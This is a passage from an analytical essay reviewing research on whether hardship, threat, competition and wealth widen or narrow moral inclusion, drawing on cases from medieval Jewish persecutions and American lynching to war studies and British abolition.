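The longest record of real scarcity comes from Europe between 1100 and 1800. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama) combines a 26-volume encyclopaedia of Jewish history with temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. The data cover 936 cities and 1,366 persecutions, of which 821 were expulsions and 545 were pogroms or similar attacks. Cold weather between April and September damages wheat, so several cold years in a row meant hunger.

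In an average five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of suffering persecution. When the previous five years had been a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, which was a typical swing, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. The researchers compared each city with itself at other times and accounted for changes across Europe in the same period. They also found that future temperatures did not predict persecution, which would have pointed to a flaw in the method.

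Other checks weaken the result. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, and without those two expulsions the chance of persecution after a cold spell rises only to about 2.5 percent. When the researchers used single years instead of five-year periods, the estimate with full controls was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Persecution was also rare even after cold spells. At 3 percent, 97 of every 100 communities had no recorded persecution.

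Much of the effect was political. Medieval rulers encouraged Jews to settle because they lent money and rulers could tax them at will. A common image at the time compared Jewish lenders to a sponge, which soaked up money from the population as interest until the king squeezed it out. Rulers therefore had good reason to protect Jewish communities, but they had to be strong enough to do it.

In 1315, the French crown let Jews return on condition that they served as moneylenders and fiscal agents. Harvests then failed repeatedly until 1321, in one of the worst famines in European history. In 1320, a popular movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north, then marched south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi, Cahors and many other towns. The king protected Jews where he could, but massacres took place where his authority was weak.

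The same pattern appears across the whole dataset. A temperature drop of a third of a degree raised the chance of persecution by about three-quarters of a percentage point where states had long been established, and by about one and a half points where they had not. Poor soil also seemed to strengthen the effect, though this faded once the researchers controlled for Europe-wide changes. A government that could keep order helped minorities in a famine, but legal limits on a ruler's power and protections for property made no clear difference.

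This evidence does not show that moral concern for Jews changed. Rulers tolerated Jews largely for revenue, which is strategic inclusion. A weak ruler facing a revolt might expel them to calm the crowd, or to seize their wealth before somebody else did, without caring any less about them than before. Popular hatred also existed in good years. Anderson and colleagues say they are explaining when and where that hatred led to expulsions and attacks, and they leave its origins to others.

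After about 1600, cold summers stopped predicting persecution. One reason may be that earlier expulsions had driven many Jews east, leaving fewer communities in western Europe to attack. Anderson and colleagues also credit stronger states and better-connected markets, which allowed a region with a bad harvest to buy grain from elsewhere. Both changes limit the damage from scarcity without requiring people to become more tolerant.

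People attacked not only Jews but also supposed witches, whom they could blame for their misfortune. Anderson and colleagues describe research by the economist Emily Oster, who found more witchcraft trials in early modern Europe after cold weather, and by Edward Miguel, who found more killings of supposed witches in modern Tanzania in years of extreme rainfall.

### Cotton prices and lynching

A more famous example appeared in psychology textbooks for decades. In 1940 Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that white mobs in the American South lynched more black people when cotton prices and the economy fell. They explained this with the frustration-aggression hypothesis, which holds that people who cannot attack the source of their frustration attack a vulnerable target instead, even one that nobody blames for the problem.

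*From Lynching to Gay Bashing* (Green, Glaser and Rich, 1998) challenged the evidence that lynching tended to rise as the economy fell. A 1988 study had removed long-run trends from the data and still found a correlation of −0.42 between lynching and an index of national business conditions. That result depended on several choices. One was to use the logarithm of the number of victims, which counts a rise from 5 to 10 as equal to one from 50 to 100 and so gives great weight to the 1920s, when lynching had become less common. The table shows the correlation after reasonable changes to these choices.

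| Years | Measure of the economy | Measure of lynching | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882–1930 | Business index | Logarithm of victims | −0.42 |
| 1882–1920 | Business index | Logarithm of victims | −0.22 |
| 1882–1930 | Business index | Number of victims | −0.20 |
| 1882–1930 | Growth in national income per person | Logarithm of victims | −0.17 |
| 1882–1938 | Business index | Logarithm of victims | −0.13 |

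The Great Depression is the most damaging test of the idea that frustration over money drove lynching, because lynchings fell in years that should have been among the worst. Hovland and Sears's data stopped in 1930, just before the largest economic collapse in American history. In 1931, income per person fell by 8.5 percent, and the number of black people killed by lynching fell from 20 to 12. In 1932, income fell by another 15.4 percent, and the number killed fell to 6.

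The sociologists Tolnay and Beck (1995) proposed a different link in *A Festival Of Violence*. They argued that lynching varied with the price of cotton because poor white and black workers competed for the same jobs. Green and colleagues thought this result was just as fragile, but the economist Christian (2014) has since revived it with better data in *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South*. The study combined county records from ten southern states between 1882 and 1930 with world cotton prices, which no single county could influence. When the price fell by one standard deviation (a typical swing), lynching in a cotton-growing county rose by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations.

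That effect is small, but what happened after the lynchings fits the competition explanation. Black workers left and farm wages rose, as white labourers would have wanted if they were driving out rivals. Christian (2017), in *Lynchings, labour, and cotton in the US south*, confirmed much of Tolnay and Beck's account but allowed that white sexual anxieties may also have played a part. His data also end in 1930, so they don't explain why lynching kept falling during the Depression.

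### The insect that reduced lynching

The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds almost entirely on cotton, crossed into Texas from Mexico in 1892. Over the next thirty years it spread across the South, destroying more than half the crop in some counties in the worst years. It travelled short distances at a time and mostly followed the wind, so its route had little to do with local politics. In *When Coercive Economies Fail*, Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020) used the weevil's arrival as a natural experiment, comparing counties that depended heavily on cotton with those that grew less of it.

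Lynching fell, although it should have increased if hardship leads to violence against outsiders. The average county had about 0.04 fewer lynchings a year, which is roughly the average rate in the whole sample. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance in the first five years and became clear only later. White southerners also put up fewer Confederate monuments.

Feigenbaum and colleagues think the explanation is that black workers could leave. With the cotton gone, many moved north, and planters who wanted to keep their workers had a reason to discourage the violence that was driving them away. But repression didn't ease in every respect. Other researchers found that black imprisonment rose in Georgia counties after the weevil arrived, and southern members of Congress became, if anything, more hostile to civil rights.

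Low prices and the weevil both hurt cotton growers, yet low prices seem to have raised lynching and the weevil seems to have lowered it. Perhaps the difference is how long each lasted. Prices stay low for a season or two, during which white labourers want fewer rivals for the available work. The weevil stayed, and over several years enough black workers left that planters began to run short of labour. This is a guess that neither study tests, but it fits the slow decline in lynching after the weevil arrived. Either way, income alone is a poor guide to the violence without knowing who was competing with black workers and who needed them.

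### Recessions and modern hate crime

Green and colleagues collected police reports of hate crimes against black, white, Jewish, Asian and gay people in New York City between 1987 and 1995. Unemployment in the city ranged from 4.3 percent in 1988 to 13 percent in 1992. The researchers checked whether attacks on each group increased in the same month as an unexpected rise in unemployment, or in any of the twelve months after it.

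Of the resulting 65 correlations, four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the four went in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The records were good enough to reveal other patterns, though. Hate crime in mostly white neighbourhoods increased as minorities moved in, and attacks on black people and attacks on white people rose and fell together, which suggests cycles of revenge. People seem to have reacted far more to the arrival of a particular group, or to an attack by one, than to the state of the economy.

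Studies elsewhere give only slightly more support to the idea that recessions cause hate crime. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime* reviews a study of Germany in the early 1990s that found no relationship between economic conditions and crimes against foreigners, and one of North Carolina that found only weak links. Its own analysis of American states from 2002 to 2008 found weak evidence that economic hardship matters. The data end just as a severe recession was beginning, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a deep one.

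Prejudice may respond to the economy more than violence does. In 1995 the sociologist Lincoln Quillian compared attitudes in twelve European countries and found the most prejudice where the economy was weak and there were many immigrants. People's own circumstances explained little of the difference between countries. This suggests that people worry about what is happening to their group, even when they are comfortable themselves. But the sample is small, and the countries differ in many other ways.

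Green and colleagues suggest that anger about the economy might rarely turn into hate crime partly because aggressive impulses fade quickly. In one early experiment, a rat that had received an electric shock was more aggressive towards another rat two seconds later, but not after six seconds. People brood for longer than rats, but lynchings and hate crimes are usually group activities that take some organising, so the impulse may fade before people act. Child abuse, which takes no organising, does rise in recessions.

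### Does disease make people avoid foreigners?

Buchanan and Powell include infection among the threat cues in their model, drawing on Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill's parasite-stress theory. The theory holds that people who grow up surrounded by signs of infectious disease become more attached to their own group and more wary of strangers. Fincher and Thornhill support it with strong correlations across cultures between disease and ethnocentric, xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes. But places with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, and these correlations can't separate the effects of disease from the effects of such conditions.

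A more direct test is to see whom people avoid. Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen found that people avoid those who look infected, whichever group they belong to, and do not avoid outgroups as such. This makes sense as a way of staying healthy, because a relative with a fever is more likely to infect you than a healthy foreigner. The finding is evidence against the simplest link between disease and xenophobia, in which the threat of disease makes people avoid outsiders in general. Disease could still lead people to shun outsiders if they believed outsiders were carrying it.

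During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bullock, Lane and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 2,000 people online for *Modelling Threat Causation for Religiosity and Nationalism in Europe*. Those who expected to catch the virus were less nationalistic than others, and so were those who worried about money. Nationalism was higher among people who perceived symbolic threats, such as a threat to their social standing or to "our way of life" from the virus.

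These results suggest that "threat" is too broad a term, but they can't establish what caused what. Nationalists in 2020 may have been more inclined to dismiss the virus. Most respondents came from a website where people do small tasks for pay, and atheists and very liberal people were over-represented. Answers to the questions about different threats were also not correlated strongly enough to form a reliable scale, and nationalism isn't the same as excluding outsiders.

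The Black Death was a far more severe test, killing about 40 percent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1353. As it spread, people accused Jews of poisoning wells and massacred whole Jewish communities. Jews suffered no worse persecution before modern times. Viewed broadly, the episode seems to show that disease turns people against outsiders.

Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and the Persecution of Minorities*, looked at individual towns and found the reverse. Persecution of Jews was less likely where the plague killed a larger share of the population. A death rate one standard deviation higher went with a probability of persecution 0.41 standard deviations lower. Before the plague, the towns it later hit hardest had persecuted Jews no more or less than other towns. The result held when the researchers used the timing of each town's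 infection, which was largely a matter of luck, to check whether the plague itself was responsible.

They attribute this to need. A town that had lost most of its people could not easily replace its Jewish lenders and merchants, so it had more to lose by killing them. High mortality protected Jews most in towns that had recently invited them to settle, towns whose population had fallen dangerously low, and towns on overland trade routes, where merchants relied on Jewish credit. It gave less protection in university towns and seaports, where other people could do the same work. Towns with so many dead also had fewer people left to form a mob, which may be part of the explanation but wouldn't account for the difference between overland trading towns and seaports.

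Being needed did not always protect lenders, because people who owed them money could gain by killing them. In the Holy Roman Empire, some bishops and city governments took advantage of the plague to steal Jewish property and destroy records of their own debts. Jedwab and colleagues also cite research on nineteenth-century Russia, where pogroms were more likely after hot growing seasons, and more likely still where Jews made up a large share of creditors.

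Culture also mattered. The protective effect was weaker in towns with a long history of persecution and in towns where the plague arrived around Easter, when religious hostility was strongest. Pope Clement VI told Christians not to blame the Jews, with limited success. The plague set off pogroms across Europe, but the number of deaths in a town was a poor predictor of whether its people would attack Jews. The well-poisoning story, which could reach a town before the disease did, put Jews in more danger than the deaths did.

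### Do people who live through war become kinder?

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 16 studies and concluded that people who had experienced more wartime violence tended to cooperate more afterwards, join more local groups and give more away in experimental games. For some years, the evidence seemed to contradict threat theories, which predict that violence makes people suspicious and selfish.

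Some of the best data come from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians. In a survey of over 10,000 households a few years later, 44 percent said that a member had died in the conflict. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than people from other households, and 2.6 points more likely to vote. Sierra Leone was unusual, though, because neither ethnicity nor religion had divided the two sides, so victims had no obvious outgroup to blame.

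Bauer and colleagues suspected that the new generosity went mainly to people's own village or group, but called this "somewhat speculative" because so few studies had tested it. Later work has strengthened the suspicion, and FREE Policy Briefs (2025) summarises several examples. Experiments in Sierra Leone and Georgia found that exposure to violence made people more generous and more averse to inequality only when dealing with members of their own group. In parts of Mali affected by conflict, participation rose in groups based on kinship and fell in organisations open to everyone.

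*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), the largest review so far, rejects much of the optimistic result. It reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries on a common scale. Wartime violence led people to join more social groups, although this effect may be exaggerated because journals tend to publish striking results. Violence did not make people more altruistic, trusting or likely to vote. It reliably made them more hostile to their former enemies and more attached to their own side, and these effects did not depend on how long ago the war had ended.

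Barceló also looked for hostility towards groups that had taken no part in the war, and found little. War victims mostly turn against the people who attacked them, which suggests that danger does not narrow moral concern in general. In some places, victims become more welcoming to other outsiders. Researchers found that Liberians who had suffered in the civil war were more willing to support refugees, and descendants of displaced people in Greece and the United States have shown similar sympathy.

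War changes communities as well as individuals, because frightened neighbours need one another for safety and for help when money runs out. Two natural experiments separate these effects. In *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, Kibris, Pickard and Uler asked a representative sample to make real donations. People who happened to have been exposed to armed conflict gave as much to their own group as other people did, but less to outsiders, and the researchers trace the difference to war trauma. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, which studies Turkish conscripts, finds that violence by itself makes people more parochial, meaning more partial to their own group, but not more cooperative. The extra cooperation in places like Sierra Leone may therefore have come from neighbours' need for one another.

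Both results also bear on whether the response to threat is fixed in childhood, as the water flea's armour is. Violence changed how conscripts regarded outsiders even though they were already adults, so the response can still change after childhood. The change then lasted, so the response does not reverse quickly.

A survey of 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq shows that the reaction can be selective. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* asked refugees to choose between benefits for themselves and benefits for someone else, whose group, sex and age the researchers varied. Refugees were less generous towards outgroup members, men and young people, the categories they found most threatening, than towards ingroup members, women and the elderly. Those with more exposure to war showed a stronger bias. Perceived danger can explain why refugees treated a young man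 and an old woman from the same outgroup differently, which group membership alone can't explain.

### Hardship, threat or competition?

Of the three, perceived threat from a particular group predicts exclusion best. It explains why war victims turn against former enemies but not other foreigners, and why a rumour about wells could do more harm than the plague. However, it predicts exclusion well partly because the two measures overlap. A person who says that a group is dangerous has already expressed an attitude towards it, and researchers often measure threat and hostility in the same questionnaire. The war studies are more convincing because they start from actual violence.

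Direct competition comes second. It fits the cotton counties and the Robbers Cave rivalry, and probably the New York neighbourhoods, though white residents there may have feared for their status as much as for their jobs or homes. Whether people fight a competitor also depends on whether anyone powerful needs that competitor, as the planters needed their workers once they began to leave.

Real hardship is by itself the weakest predictor of exclusion. At most, it roughly doubled the danger to Jews in medieval towns, in societies that already hated them and often could not protect them. In the modern United States, its effect on hate crime is hard to detect.

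Green and colleagues think leaders often turn hardship into hostility by telling people whom to blame for their losses. The Ku Klux Klan recruited in economically depressed areas in the 1970s, and propaganda about black workers taking white jobs helped start the St Louis riots of 1917. By contrast, southern officials who defended lynching usually accused black people of moral crimes and said little about the economy, which may be why the Depression did not bring more lynching. All this supports Buchanan and Powell's claim that inclusion can erode when people believe outsiders have become dangerous, but there is much less support for the idea that a fall in income is enough.

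## Are richer and safer societies more inclusive?

Buchanan and Powell are mainly interested in conditions that last for generations, rather than bad harvests and recessions, which pass within a few years. If inclusive morality is a luxury good, it should be most common in societies that have been rich and safe for a long time. Surveys find more tolerance in rich Western countries than in most poor ones, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from wealth and how much from democracy, schools, markets or long periods of peace.

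### Growing up secure

In *Cultural Evolution*, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that people's values depend on whether they can take survival for granted, especially while growing up. For most of history, people lived just above starvation. People in such conditions tend to unite behind a strong leader and against outsiders, which he calls the Authoritarian Reflex. After the Second World War, rich countries had fast growth, welfare states and no wars between major powers. Children who grew up there worried less about survival, and as adults they cared more about choosing how to live and were more tolerant of foreigners, gay people and other outgroups.

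This kind of change is slow at first because it depends on secure young people replacing their elders, but it can speed up later. Attitudes to homosexuality and women's equality shifted gradually until the new views seemed dominant in rich countries. Pressure to conform, which had held tolerance back, then began to spread it. So some people in rich countries may be tolerant because their neighbours are, whether or not they feel secure themselves.

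Inglehart's evidence comes from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which covered more than 100 countries between 1981 and 2014. Countries where people valued self-expression highly were much more likely to pass laws favourable to gay people and had more women in senior positions. These values began changing decades before the laws did, so the laws can't have started the shift in values.

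Later survey results are less consistent. Between 1981 and 2022, tolerance rose steadily in the West but hardly at all across Asia and Africa as a whole, although many Asian countries became much richer. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled in the two decades after 2000, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Wealth may increase acceptance in both places, but religion, politics and history clearly matter a lot too.

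Inglehart also has to explain why xenophobic movements have grown in rich countries. He blames inequality and the loss of secure jobs, and notes that these societies still have abundant resources. On his account, abundance protects outsiders only if most people expect a share of it. The Brexit vote, one of his examples, is a somewhat awkward fit for this account. Most British voters over 50 chose to leave the European Union, though many of them had grown up in the secure post-war decades. Younger voters, who had grown up even richer, mostly chose to remain. Childhood security may make people more tolerant on average, but it doesn't determine how they will react to later events.

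### Getting richer

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2007) thinks, in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, that rising incomes matter more for inclusion than high ones. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people, and success in one comparison partly makes up for failure in the other. A family that lives better than it did ten years ago cares less about staying ahead of its neighbours, so it has less reason to resent an immigrant who is catching up. If incomes stop rising, people can feel they are doing better only by gaining on others. People also get used to what they have, so a rich country that stops growing loses the benefit.

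A poor country can therefore become more tolerant before it becomes rich. Friedman's example is South Korea, which grew quickly for 25 years and turned from a dictatorship into a democracy somewhat later. He also links the treatment of immigrants in the United States to the state of the economy.

| Period | Living standards | Treatment of immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| After the Civil War | Strong industrial growth | The anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s largely disappeared |
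| 1880s and 1890s | Long agricultural depression | "Extremely ugly" agitation returned |
| Early 1900s | Growth resumed | The public mood favoured "Americanizing" large numbers of newcomers |
| Early 1920s | Two downturns | Congress imposed discriminatory quotas, and the Ku Klux Klan reached its greatest influence |
| 1965 | Middle of a record expansion | Congress replaced the quotas |
| Late 1980s and early 1990s | Stagnating incomes | Several states tried to deny immigrants public benefits |
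| Late 1990s | Strong growth | Immigration faded as a political issue |

Friedman admits that the 1930s are a major exception, because American democracy became stronger during the Depression. He suggests that hardship was so widespread that people felt they were all in it together. But in the same decade, officials pressed several hundred thousand people of Mexican descent, many of them American citizens, to leave the country. The Depression seems to have increased concern among people already seen as belonging while reducing it towards some who were not, and a single measure of "openness" would not show both changes.

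Friedman also lists European exceptions. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s and France adopted ambitious labour reforms in the 1930s, though neither country was then enjoying the good times his theory requires. He replies that he is describing a tendency, not a law of physics. That is reasonable, but with so few cases, a historian can easily make them fit by choosing when each period begins and ends. Congress also kept its national quotas for immigrants through the booms of the 1920s and 1950s. A review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* of Friedman's longer book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), called his evidence considerable but "not all of it convincing".

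In 2007 Friedman thought China would probably move towards democracy if it kept growing at the same rate. It grew fast for another decade but remained a one-party state, and from 2017 it interned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, on a huge scale. Three decades of rising incomes did not protect the Uyghurs from a state that treated them as a threat and justified the camps as a defence against terrorism and separatism.

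### Energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy determines how its people can best organise themselves, and that societies with values that suit that organisation outcompete the rest. Foragers, who capture less than 10,000 kilocalories per person a day, including food and fuel, own little and move often. They tend to reject hierarchy but tolerate a lot of violence. Farming societies capture more energy but need disciplined labour, and their people mostly accept kings, lords and the subordination of women. Americans use around 230,000 kilocalories per person a day. An economy on that scale works best with educated, mobile workers and peaceful markets, so its people come to dislike violence and inherited rank.

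In Morris's theory, more energy doesn't always bring more equality. Farmers captured more energy than foragers but treated many of their own people worse. Morris explains equality by which arrangements a way of life rewards, so his theory has more to do with need than with abundance. A factory owner who refuses to hire women or minorities loses good workers, while a landlord may gain by keeping peasants subordinate. Morris also writes mainly about rank and violence within a society, and a society can treat its members as equals without caring about foreigners.

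The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, replying in the same book, objected that values can serve the function Morris gives them only if people think they are true. A peasant obeys the king because he believes that God chose the king. If he came to think that the belief existed only to keep the harvest coming in, he would have no reason to go on obeying. People can therefore question their values, and some change them. Morris can accept this and say that competition still determines which changes last. But his theory then explains why some moral ideas survive, but not where they come from, and it can't easily explain why neighbouring societies with the same source of energy end up with such different values.

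### Markets and strangers

Experiments on markets show in more detail how people treat strangers. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a stranger they won't play again. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Someone who cares only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

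The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in small societies around the world. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who traded little, offered 26 percent on average, while Western students typically offer 40 to 50 percent. In a study of 15 populations, published in 2010, Henrich's team measured market integration by the share of their food that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. Populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. They also did so in the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, so fear of rejection doesn't explain the pattern.

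Buchanan and Powell think this is because regular trade lets people see strangers as possible partners instead of people to fear or ignore. However, the other player in these games was usually an anonymous member of the same community, so the games show how people treat someone they can't identify, who may not be an outsider. Trade is also not the only source of generosity. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who have to cooperate closely at sea, offered more than half.

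*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* reports experiments with 543 people in 13 Greenland villages where some residents took part in markets and others did not. Participants had a chance to break a rule at someone else's expense. Those outside the market treated fellow villagers better than outsiders, while those in it treated both groups alike. Differences between villages cannot explain this result, because the study compared people within the same village. The result also held after the researchers allowed for income, childhood and family ties. But people who already felt comfortable with strangers may have been readier to take market jobs.

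Historical evidence points the same way. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust and about moral rules that apply to everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Markets, Culture, and Cooperation in 1850-1920 U.S* (2025) describes research by the economists Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz on American counties that gained access to markets as the railways spread. Tolerance and trust in strangers rose in these counties, and people relied less on relatives. Migrants to better-connected places changed quickly, especially if they worked in commerce, which suggests that adults can adapt within their own lifetimes.

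The kind of market also matters. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different forms of pay. In low-income countries, workers who competed for prizes became more committed to moral rules, particularly in their treatment of outgroup members. More productive workers also gave more to charity, while less productive workers gave less. This suggests that markets can make winners more generous and losers less so. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of traders with non-traders.

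### Comparing whole countries

Unlike these studies, *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) measures how wide a person's moral circle is. It uses the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which respondents place 30 entities in circles of concern. The survey covered 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46 out of 90, and the respondent's country accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Income per person, general prosperity, democracy, the murder rate and economic inequality (measured by the Gini coefficient) did not predict scores.

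Within countries, people who trusted others had slightly wider moral circles, and people who thought there was a large gap between rich and poor had slightly narrower ones. Both differences were less than one point out of 90. Lower trust seemed to explain part of the link between perceived inequality and narrower circles.

This is evidence against a large effect of national wealth, but it can't rule out a modest one. The respondents were students with an average age of 22, and students in a poor country often come from its better-off families. Richer countries were also over-represented. The researchers estimated the effects of income, prosperity and democracy together, and because the three are usually correlated, their separate effects are hard to isolate. The total score also doesn't distinguish concern for foreigners from concern for forests.

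Wealth plays a larger role in studies of prejudice towards particular groups, though not a uniform one. In 2008 the sociologists Robert Andersen and Tina Fetner compared attitudes to homosexuality in 35 democracies. People in more unequal countries were less tolerant. Professionals and managers were more tolerant in richer countries, but national wealth made little difference to the working class. In 2013 the economists Niclas Berggren and Therese Nilsson found that countries with freer markets were more tolerant of gay people, but the link with tolerance of other races was weak. "Tolerance" may therefore combine several attitudes with different causes, and a rich country could become much more accepting of homosexuality but only slightly more welcoming to foreigners.

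Such correlations also don't show what causes what. Friedman notes that a society that bars women and minorities from many jobs wastes much of its labour, so inclusion can make a country richer. Kirkland and colleagues point out that people with wide moral circles may find it easier to trust. A third factor, such as an effective state, could produce both wealth and tolerance by keeping order and enforcing contracts between strangers. Railway building and random assignment help because tolerance can't have caused them. But researchers can't randomly assign two centuries of growth to a country, so the best available evidence for changes on that scale is history.

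### Why did Britain turn against slavery?

Buchanan and Powell treat British abolition as their main historical test. By the late eighteenth century, Britain was unusually productive and safe, the law protected property, and new measures were reducing the danger from smallpox. They think these conditions allowed people to care about strangers. But they accept that other countries about as rich and secure had much weaker anti-slavery movements.

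They attribute the difference to mass literacy, independent printing presses, freedom of association and a Parliament that was increasingly sensitive to public opinion. Quakers and other Protestants outside the Church of England led the campaign. Unlike that church, which owned slaves, they did not depend on government money. Abolitionists published drawings of people packed into slave ships, circulated the life stories of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar, and delivered petitions so large that several men had to carry them. They also told Britons who were proud of their own natural rights that Africans had the same rights.

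The Netherlands was rich and commercial, with a lively press and one of the most literate populations in Europe. Yet it produced no mass movement against slavery and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863, so wealth, literacy and printing were not enough. The Dutch lacked organised campaigning on the British scale.

The historian Eric Williams gave a very different explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery because they were no longer profitable. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and British manufacturers wanted free trade instead of laws that protected West Indian planters. He thought the humanitarians succeeded because Britain no longer needed slavery and economic interests now favored abolition.

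Seymour Drescher answered Williams in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to the deliberate killing of a healthy business. Drescher showed that the West Indies had a larger share of British trade in the years around 1807 than before the American Revolution. The slave revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had removed the biggest competitor, and Britain had captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana that planters wanted enslaved people to work. Defenders of Williams, such as the historian David Ryden, reply that there was a sugar glut just before Parliament acted. A glut might explain why planters resisted less in 1807, but it hardly explains a permanent ban. Williams's case is stronger for 1833, when Jamaica was struggling to compete with Cuba and Brazil, though part of Jamaica's weakness came from the 1807 ban, which stopped British planters from importing enslaved workers.

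The later costs of abolition are also evidence against the view that Britain acted out of economic self-interest. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years, several times the share that rich countries now give in foreign aid. The estimate includes economic losses as well as the cost of naval patrols, so it depends on assumptions about how trade would otherwise have grown. Some 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, by their estimate. Kaufmann and Pape argue that religious reformers drove the campaign because they wanted to cleanse their own country of sin, rather than out of a general love of humanity. In their account, the reformers had enough votes in a divided Parliament to make politicians bargain with them.

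Safety explains less than the luxury-good hypothesis suggests. Britain outlawed the slave trade in the middle of its wars with Napoleon. Fear had stalled the campaign in the 1790s, when the French Revolution and the revolt in Saint-Domingue led many Britons to see reform as dangerous. But in 1806 abolitionists used the war to win a ban on supplying slaves to enemy colonies. By then the main threat was France, which abolition did nothing to help. A society under serious threat can evidently include a group that it doesn't blame for the threat.

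Wealth probably made the campaign affordable, since a country living close to hunger could not have given up so much income for so long. It also paid for newspapers, meetings and postage. But wealth does not explain why people came to think slavery was wrong or how a bill got through Parliament, and Britain's planters were rich too. The Act of 1833 shows how much influence slaveholders still had. Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation, gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, and made most of those people keep working without pay as "apprentices" until 1838.

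Growing wealth did not keep societies inclusive either. Britain and the United States became much richer after abolition, yet Buchanan and Powell describe the period from about 1840 to 1945 as a century of "scientific racism". British abolitionists had focused much of their effort on the suffering of enslaved people, but their American successors had to focus on rebutting claims that black people were naturally inferior, which defenders of slavery took from an increasingly prestigious science. Buchanan and Powell rightly say that their theory never predicted steady progress, but the reversal means that a literate public and a free press can spread arguments for exclusion as well as inclusion.

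### Has the circle really widened?

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that there is a general trend toward moral inclusion. Ancient Greeks consulted gods about matters of state and gave them food, art and land, while modern builders clear sacred places if the project is profitable enough. People once tended their ancestors' graves and carried out their wishes, but now few can name their great-grandparents, and courts override the wills of the dead. Gwern argues that believers in an expanding circle leave out such cases by treating the excluded beings as unreal or unimportant, which assumes what they set out to prove.

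The cases differ in strength. If gods don't exist, nobody lost anything when people stopped sacrificing to them. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that people stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them. The dead once existed and had wishes, so neglecting them is a better example of narrowing, at least for anyone who thinks the dead can still have interests. Prisoners certainly exist, and the US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008. Gwern doubts that modern imprisonment is kinder than a fixed number of lashes. There are no comparable figures for earlier centuries, so this is evidence of how badly a rich society can treat some of its members, but not that it treats them worse than before.

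Gwern's example of treason is the most relevant to safety. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. It has two friendly neighbours, two oceans and the world's strongest military, so a modern traitor could do it little harm. It did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for passing on secrets about nuclear weapons, the one danger that could have destroyed the country. Gwern suspects that the leniency would vanish if the country faced a serious threat again. If so, the leniency results from safety, as the luxury-good hypothesis predicts, and is little evidence of how much Americans value a traitor's life.

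A post on the blog Bayesian Investor adds that economic progress has fairly objective measures, such as life expectancy, while people judge the moral circle by their current views about who belongs in it. Judged this way, past changes will look like progress even if they were only fads. The post also suggests that practical advantages and disadvantages drove most of the expansion and that principle contributed only a little. That may be right as a rule, but British abolition is a large exception. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* adds that giving less moral weight to ancestors or sacred objects may be an improvement, and that women, who were rarely outside the circle altogether, mostly gained moral weight within it.

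Researchers can avoid some of this bias by choosing the groups and questions before they see the results, as the World Values Survey does when it repeats a question for forty years. But the choice of questions still reflects modern concerns. Rich Western countries do well on the survey's questions about immigrants and gay people, but they might come last on a question about what people owe to their dead grandparents.

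## How does a secure group treat those it can use or do without?

A safe and rich group may still want an outsider's land, labour or flesh, or may have no use for the outsider at all. These cases are the hardest test of the luxury-good hypothesis because neither fear nor hunger explains much of what the stronger group does.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist mistreatment or make humans regret it. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever humans wanted, and only human compassion would protect them.

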